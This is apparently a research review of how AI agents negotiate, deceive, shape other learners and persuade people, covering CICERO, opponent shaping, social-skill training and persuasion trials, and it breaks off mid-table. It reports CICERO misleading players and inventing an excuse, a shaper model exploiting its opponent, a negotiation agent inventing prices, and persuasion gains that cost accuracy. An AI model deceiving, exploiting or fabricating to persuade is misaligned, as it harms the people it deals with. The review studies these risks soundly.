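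The team describes this as revealing too much, which was true in the experiment because a receiver fitted to many messages could subtract the bias. A person who asks for advice once can't do that, and if they believe the false number, they will act exactly as the biased adviser wants. The models could use better strategies when prompted. When told how many intervals to use, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval solution, to six decimals, in 80% of its messages at the smallest bias.

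Unlike in the one-shot model, participants in real conversations may deal with each other again. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation, a record of reliable behaviour and repeated dealings among the things that can make cheap talk credible. These conditions are common in the board game Diplomacy, and an AI that could negotiate in it was a landmark of 2022.

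### How CICERO planned and spoke

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Armies often need another player's support to advance, but no promise is binding. Meta's program CICERO played the game, negotiating in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it worked.

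It first predicted what the other players would do. A network trained on human games estimated how likely people were to make each move, given the board and the conversation. A planning algorithm then adjusted these estimates on the assumption that players also want to do well. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move was

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is the estimate from human games, Q(a) is the value of the move to that player, and λ sets how closely the prediction stays with human habit. Suppose that after a promise to withdraw, people withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20%, and that attacking is worth 1 point more. With λ at 1 the predicted chance of an attack is 40%, and with λ at 0.5 it is 65%. The program repeated the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on everyone else's.

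CICERO's predictions changed with the conversation. In one example, CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. It predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw if it accepted the truce, and about a 90% chance that England would attack if it replied with hostility.

CICERO then chose an "intent", meaning a set of moves for itself and for the player it was writing to. For itself, it used the move it currently planned to make. For the other player, it picked the move that was best for CICERO from those that were likely or would benefit that player. It recalculated the intent every time it sent or received a message.

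A language model turned the intent into a message. The team trained it on 40,408 human games with nearly 13 million messages, after a second model had labelled each message with the moves it implied. They trained the second model only on games in which a lie detector classified the players' messages as sincere. Experts found 93% of the messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

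Finally, filters removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that didn't fit the intent. A third filter predicted how everyone would respond to a draft and rejected it if sending it would make CICERO's planned move less valuable, for instance by warning a player of CICERO's coming attack.

CICERO's designers couldn't rely only on having copies of the program play each other. Earlier negotiating agents trained that way had succeeded at their task in language nobody could read, as one would expect from Lewis's game. So Meta's team trained CICERO's strategy in games against itself but penalised it for straying too far from human play.

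CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who hadn't been told it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with their 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

Skill at moving armies probably explains more of CICERO's success at Diplomacy than skill at talking does. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, some of which could send messages. Playing France, the easiest country, added 2.8 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) compared with playing Russia. The best form of communication added 0.2, which could be chance. In another 24 games with people, CICERO won 20, but people followed only 10.9% of its suggestions that went against their own plans, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from each other.

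### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". On Reddit the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that the program "does not intentionally lie" but might not make a move it had discussed. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on CICERO, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that it played better when it didn't lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer honestly when asked about its plans. Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* likewise reported that early, more deceptive versions had done badly.

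Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed the game transcripts and called CICERO "an expert liar". In their main example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England against any such invasion. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

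In another game CICERO, as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray it. After a ten-minute breakdown kept CICERO out of a game, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO planned the attack before it reassured England. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* replies that, strictly speaking, it could, because CICERO revised its plan after every message and so might have meant each one when it sent it. That includes the last message, which told Germany that England thought it had France's support. But the essay calls this reading absurd and argues that what matters is whether the program's words and moves misled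 another player. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies CICERO as deceptive because of its effects, while accepting that nobody designed it to deceive.

The transcripts are good evidence that CICERO misled England, but weaker evidence of premeditation, because they omit the plan behind each message. CICERO may have switched plans, or it may have kept its plan to attack while the filter missed a message that contradicted it. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with any plan, and the honesty controls covered only moves on the board. The language model probably just wrote what a person would have written.

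The designers' claim is true only in a narrow sense. CICERO had no step that searched for useful lies, but it discarded truthful messages that would have hurt its position, and it had little incentive to keep its word. When it chose its final move, it gave a small bonus to moves that people would make after the same conversation. It would break an agreement for a gain of about 0.014 on its own scale of value, even if people were 99 times as likely to keep the agreement as to break it.

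Calling CICERO an "expert liar" goes too far in the other direction. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a detector that compared players' promises with their final orders. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it couldn't recognise false promises of alliance. People still suspected that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They also lied to CICERO more often, with lies to it making up 3.7% of all the messages they sent, compared with 0.6% for lies to each other.

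These counts don't show whether CICERO broke a promise because it lied or because it later changed its plan. To find out, researchers would have to compare each message with CICERO's intent at the time it sent the message. CICERO computes that intent as a list of moves, which makes the comparison possible in a way it isn't for a human player.

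## How agents learn social behaviour by interacting

CICERO learned its strategy partly from games against copies of itself, so its opponents were changing while it learned. Most reinforcement learning methods assume the environment stays the same. A program learning its way through a maze can rely on the walls staying in place, but if the maze contains a second learner, some of what the program has learned may be out of date.

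Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting at a narrow doorway. Each finds that the other usually waits, so over the same week both learn to drive straight through, and they collide. Each has adapted to how the other used to behave. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, because it changes for each agent as the other learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe a second difficulty: many games have several stable outcomes, and agents that each pursue their own reward often settle on a bad one.

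### A reward for influencing others

One way to get agents to coordinate is to pay them for affecting each other. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the reward

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game, c is a reward for influence, and α and β set how much each counts. To calculate c, the agent compares what its partner is likely to do now with what the partner would have done on average across all the actions the agent might have taken:

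c = Σ p(x | a) × ln[p(x | a) / p(x)]

Here p(x | a) is the probability that the partner does x after the agent does a, and p(x) is the average of that probability over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each. The sum covers everything the partner might do. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

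Suppose the partner does X with probability 0.9 after action A and 0.1 after action B, and the agent chooses A and B equally often. The average probability of X is then 0.5, and the agent's influence when it chooses A is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

B gives the same figure. If the partner ignores the agent, the probabilities after A and B both equal the average, so every logarithm is zero and the influence is zero.

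The agent also has to vary its behaviour to influence its partner. If it chose A nine times in ten, its average influence would fall to 0.15 nats, and if it always chose A, it would have no influence, even if the partner was watching closely. The reward therefore favours actions that give the partner information.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which five agents pick apples for a point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents strip the field. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained with the influence reward stood still except when it was going for an apple. Its movements became a signal to another agent, which couldn't see the apples from where it was and changed its plans when the first one moved.

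The researchers tried three versions of the reward. The first took the partner's probabilities directly from the partner's network. The second let agents send symbols and rewarded them for symbols that influenced others. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and used its predictions to estimate its own influence. The table shows the total apples and fines for the whole group.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
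|---|---|---|
| Reward from the game only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalised unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than training on the game's reward alone, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method had an advantage because it let agents see each other's rewards. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because those groups scored misleadingly well with one fewer picker.

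*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula doesn't measure whether the influence benefits the partner. The 0.37 nats would be the same whether X meant accepting a gift or running away. In a small test, one agent could free another from a box or ignore it and eat apples. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and ordinary agents never did. Opening the box was the action with the largest effect on the other agent, so the result isn't evidence of kindness. If the agent could only have affected the other by locking the box, the same reward would presumably have favoured locking it.

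Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions may be uncooperative, but argue that influence through messages must be useful to the listener. The listener learns to act only from its own reward in the game, so it will learn to ignore messages that don't help. The agents that messages influenced most tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a listener needs repeated dealings to learn whom to ignore, so this doesn't protect someone who receives a single fraudulent message. The researchers say the result may not hold for one-off encounters.

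### Steering how another agent learns

The influence reward concerns the partner's next action, while opponent shaping aims at how the partner changes over time. An "opponent" here is any other learner, including a friendly one. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how the two agents play, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

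V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take in its own learning, and η is the size of that step. The other agent's step depends partly on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can work out how a change in its own behaviour would change what the other one learns. If each agent has a single number to adjust, the update is

Δθ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

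where δ is the size of agent 1's step. The part before the plus sign is what a naive learner would do. The part after it multiplies how much agent 1 gains when the other agent changes by how strongly agent 1 can affect the direction of that change.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. In the version Foerster and colleagues used, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Cooperating therefore always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 responds to cooperation by cooperating in the next round with probability x, and never cooperates after a defection. In a long game, their average rewards per round are about

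V₁ = −2 + 2y − xy

V₂ = −2 − y + 2xy

A naive agent 1 lowers x because ∂V₁/∂x is −y, meaning that returning favours reduces its score. Agent 2 gains from cooperating only while x is above 0.5, so once x drops below that, it learns to defect, and both agents end up with −2.

LOLA adds η × (2 − x) × 2, which is always positive. If x and y are both 0.5, the whole bracket equals −0.5 + 3η, so agent 1 raises x as long as η is more than about 0.17. Agent 1 learns to return favours because that teaches agent 2 to cooperate.

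Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five numbers, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Pairs of naive learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of the time they played in line with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

Those agents could read each other's parameters, which real opponents rarely allow. In a harder game, two agents collected red and blue coins, and each lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Naive learners took whatever coin was nearest. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

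LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents that act as if the other will give way. According to *LOQA* (2024), the 2018 paper's remedy is to blend LOLA with a more cautious learning rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

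Other researchers developed "model-free" methods that don't use the derivatives. The shaper keeps playing while its opponent goes through several rounds of learning, and updates itself only afterwards, using the total reward from the whole period. It doesn't need to know how the opponent learns.

### Reciprocity or extortion

In the worked example, agent 1 can do better than returning every favour. If it returns them all (x = 1) and agent 2 always cooperates, each gets −1. If x is 0.6, agent 2 still does slightly better by always cooperating (−1.8) than by never cooperating (−2), while agent 1 gets −0.6. Game theorists call this extortion, because agent 2's best response is to cooperate even though agent 1 keeps most of the benefit. An agent that can teach another to cooperate can therefore use that ability for reciprocity or extortion, depending on how much it gives back.

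A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored −1.28 to the learner's −1.54, and both did better than two naive learners would have. Language models trained with a model-free method have produced far more lopsided results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, played 20-round games. One copy, the shaper, updated after every five games, while its opponent updated after every game. The shaper's prompt also included a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

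| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1, so the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it got 0.10. Extortion can't explain this, because a player being extorted still gains a little by cooperating. The shaper exploited how its opponent learned. It cooperated a lot at first, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew almost all of its cooperation.

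In the Stag Hunt, the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its opponent, and shaping led pairs to hunt stag when they would usually have settled for hare. The researchers also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. It then taught its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's average payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. The same method could help or harm the opponent, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

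The players could only name a move, so the experiment didn't test the effect of conversation. It also required an opponent that retrained after every game, which an assistant talking to a stranger normally doesn't do. But an agent can be exploitable without retraining if it adapts during a game, as Weis and colleagues showed with small networks playing 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Researchers first trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, which taught it to identify its type of opponent and adapt. Then they froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, because each pushed the other to cooperate and neither could gain by giving little in return.

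The whole sequence also happened without separate stages when agents played half their games against fixed strategies and half against another learner. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them at the start who their opponent was. They seem to have needed practice at working out who they were facing.

This is encouraging for populations of equally capable agents, but less so for a person or a weaker program that adapts to a shaper and can't shape it in return. The frozen agent is in roughly that position.

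### Learning from conversation

To learn from conversation, a language model needs situations to talk in and a way to score what happens. SOTOPIA, a role-play environment from 2023, provides both. It gives each of two characters a background, a secret and a private goal. For example, Sophia may want $2.00 a pound for her apples while Mia wants to pay $1.50. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports that SOTOPIA has 450 tasks, 70 of them especially hard. It also reports that a conversation ends after 20 turns or when a character leaves.

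A language model usually acts as judge and scores each character on seven scales:

- Goal completion, believability and knowledge run from 0 to 10.
- Relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5.
- Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them.

*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports an unweighted average of the seven scores, so fully achieving a goal offsets the worst possible breach of social rules.

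In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on SOTOPIA by having it play both characters. They first trained it on example conversations. It then completed about 3,200 conversations, with up to five turns per character, and GPT-5 scored each character at the end. The combined score was the reward. Because a single score gives little information about which remarks produced it, the training method divided the credit first among the turns and then among the tokens within each turn.

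Scores from self-play can't show much progress, because when the characters' goals conflict, one's gain is usually the other's loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the trained model talk to the original one in 100 conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the judge. The trained model scored moderately higher than the original on the scales used in training. It also did better than a version of the same model that other researchers had trained by rewarding individual remarks. The gains were larger on five new scales, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. In one conversation, the model argued for eating fried chicken that night by promising to go to a salad bar the next day.

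The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Lying is part of the game, but here the reward depended on which side won, with no separate reward for lying. Playing as the werewolves, the trained model won 72% of games, up from about 55%. Of the werewolves that survived to the end, 59% had posed as villagers, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier.

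The Werewolf model first learned from games between human experts, and GPT-5 checked every remark during training, so Jiang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that rich social intelligence "can emerge without human supervision". One side always wins, however badly it plays, so without the checks training would reward nonsense from the winners. Small models tended to repeat the rules of the game or mix languages. A remark that failed the check received no reward, and the researchers stopped training when too many failed. They report that training collapsed without such measures.

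### Rewards calculated from the deal

SocialRL, which Hua and colleagues at Microsoft developed in 2026, doesn't need a judge to score its outcomes. It trains agents to represent somebody in six kinds of negotiation where a program can calculate what the result was worth to that person. When a buyer haggles over an item, for instance, the reward is

(highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

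with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If the seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer hopes to pay $209, a deal at $240 earns the buyer's agent 0.53. In the meeting task, the best time when both people are free scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Failing to agree also scores 0 in that task.

Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each task. For the two price tasks, they first had to train the model to imitate example negotiations, because it hardly ever made a low opening offer on its own. The table compares the results with those of larger OpenAI models.

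| Model | Haggling over a listing | Marketplace purchase | Meeting time | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.301 | 0.389 |
| Trained on that task | 0.583 | 0.838 | 0.540 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.727 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.702 | 0.708 |

Much of the gain came from revealing and conceding less. Before training, 62% of the marketplace agent's opening messages revealed the most its client could pay or mentioned a budget limit. After training, almost none did. In the haggling task, the share of opening offers below the buyer's target price rose from 3% to 78%. For the $275 item, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid full price, while the trained model opened at $150 and paid $190.

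The skills didn't transfer evenly between tasks. Practice at haggling raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but practice at arranging meetings cut the haggling score from 0.318 to 0.167. A model trained on all six tasks in turn averaged 0.627 when the order was chosen to limit such losses, and 0.562 when it was chosen to increase them. These results are a reason to doubt that "social skill" is a single ability.

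The agents also learned to pursue one side's share, because that was what the reward measured. In the price tasks, a better result for the buyer is a worse one for the seller. The meeting agent reached an agreement in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a model trained only on the marketplace task, but it got its client the best available time more often (38% against 16%). It had no reason to accept the worst time, because that scored no higher than having no meeting. An assistant trained this way would be a good advocate for Ines, but the reward doesn't suit her if she needs the meeting more than a particular day.

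### Can a model judge social skill?

A judge that only reads a transcript may reward the appearance of social skill. The promise of a salad tomorrow counted as "strategic commitment", but the conversation ended that evening, so the model could score well on promises without having to keep one. Jiang and colleagues also illustrate empathy with a remark by Amara, who has hurt Mia in an argument and wants to make up. She thanks Mia for supporting her work and for reminding her to be more mindful, but doesn't apologise. A single remark out of context is weak evidence, but this one sounds more empathetic than it is.

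The evaluation can't settle the matter because GPT-5 gave the training rewards and GPT-5-Chat judged the results, so a habit that both models scored highly would look like progress. The five new scales have the same problem, since GPT-5-Chat applied them too, and the paper reports no human ratings. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* takes a useful precaution by having DeepSeek-v4-pro judge the finished conversations and keeping its scores out of the training reward. The trained agent therefore can't have learned directly what DeepSeek-v4-pro scores highly, but different language models may still give high scores to the same habits.

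The negotiations in *Mind or Message?* read well, but most of the deals could have been better for both sides. A judge that looked only at tone and reasoning could easily have rated the negotiations highly.

The objection is weaker when a judge can check the score against the transcript. If Sophia wanted $2.00 a pound and agreed to $1.80, a judge can see how far she fell short. The Werewolf results are also better evidence than the SOTOPIA scores, since the rules decide who won. But relationship and empathy scores can't be checked this way because the characters have no feelings, and the SOTOPIA gains mainly show that the model learned to write conversations that GPT models rate highly.

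Real people can provide a check. In the Reddit threads that Zamani and colleagues used, the person who posted an opinion decided whether a reply had changed it. But people's reactions are an imperfect reward too. A model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them, and a model trained on whether they change their minds can learn to persuade them of false claims.

Calculated rewards have a similar weakness. Hua and colleagues found that their haggling agent began citing market prices, some of them invented, although the task gave it no information about the market. References to the market or to comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6% of its messages after it imitated the example negotiations, and the reward did not penalise made-up prices. A judge scoring for persuasiveness might also have given them high marks. The program running the negotiation has a record of every fact the agent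 was given, so a second model could check the agent's claims against that record and deduct points for inventions. That model would still be a judge, but it would judge something much narrower than whether the agent seems socially skilled.

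## How far conversational AI changes people's beliefs

Researchers use randomised trials to test whether a language model changes what real people believe, which a judge's score can't show. In these trials, chance decides who talks with a persuasive model. In most of the several trials run with thousands of participants since late 2024, a single conversation shifted opinions a good deal. A recent field experiment, which came closer to ordinary use, found an effect about a tenth as large.

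### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that their town should ban cars from the centre. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the ban, while the other half talk to one about gardening. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group now averages 61 and the second 51, the effect is 10 percentage points. The gardening group is the control group. Its members never heard the arguments, so any change in their answers comes from something else, such as thinking about the question twice.

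A 10-point effect on a scale from 0 to 100 is an average. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people by 50 and the rest not at all. Some researchers count supporters instead, so a 10-point effect means ten more supporters in every hundred people. Others report the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers differ. In the field experiment, 0.36 standard deviations came to about half a step on a scale from 1 to 5, which would be about 12 points out of 100.

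### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on conversations between 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models that argued for 707 political positions. Each participant talked with one model. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved their views by 9.4 points.

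A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more. The table shows what else the researchers varied.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
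| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Using personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build its own highly persuasive model, without the safeguards a commercial developer might add. Training models instead to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

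Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. A developer's ordinary post-training can matter as much as training aimed at persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

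Personal information made the models more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. The team tried telling the model what the participant thought at the start and why, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point. This fits with Moore and colleagues' games, where o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing. But the result may understate the effect of tailoring, since even a model without personal information can adapt to someone's replies during a nine-minute conversation.

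### Many claims in a short time

The team tested eight prompting strategies, and giving facts and evidence worked best. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of this. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and called the total its information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across everything they tested, and for 75% among commercial models. However, they randomised the prompts and models, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies.

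*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed a UK policy by text with either a human or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

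| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

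Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. A practice tool let them argue with the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After the coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7, when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

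This is much better evidence for the role of information, although the restriction changed the length of the replies, the wait before them and the number of claims together. Participants' ratings suggest which of these mattered. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well they felt it understood them. The number of claims was also more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was human.

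The researchers don't know why claims have this effect. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it.

The tie is not very reassuring, because the humans were coached debaters and the AI was under limits that no real campaign would impose. But the rules also restricted the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments also paired strangers and used only text, so people may be more persuasive in person or with somebody who already trusts them.

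### Getting people to give money

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For their fourth experiment, they therefore instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

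The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. But the sum was small, and giving up part of an unexpected bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When the team offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

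### An instruction that doesn't help every model

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the information prompt from the *Science* trials to seven newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 minimum wage in the United States and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many more people in every hundred agreed with the model's position than in the control group in the second experiment.

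| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok look small relative to the wide margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because the older GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment, scoring 12.7 compared with 17.1.

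To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten techniques. Named sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion. Calls to action, such as urging people to sign a petition, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 used these most with the plain prompt. The causation may run the other way, since models may suggest petitions more often to people who already seem to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent the sources and numbers were, not how many claims the model made, so they don't refute the link between persuasion and the number of claims. The results do show that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less persuasive.

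The first experiment also compared chatbots with a real campaign video. On immigration, the chatbots won over about 20 in every 100 people and the video about 14. Chen and colleagues note that a similar comparison with older models found no significant difference. However, the chatbots had more room to make their case, writing a median of 614 words, far more than anyone could say in a 30- to 60-second advertisement.

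People seem harder to persuade about political candidates. PsyPost reports that in trials by Lin and colleagues, conversations of about six minutes changed support for US candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is still a larger effect than most advertisements have.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A model that produces facts very quickly may get many of them wrong. In the Science trials, a language model with web search judged 81% of the AI's claims to be accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it had other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate what would happen if someone chose every setting to maximise persuasion:

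| | Average version | Most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce many facts. In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Being wrong therefore does a persuader little harm, at least during the conversation.

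In these trials, the models argued for policies on which reasonable people disagree. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion about claims that are usually false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the researchers measured how far the person's belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. They used no control group because earlier trials had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

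| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
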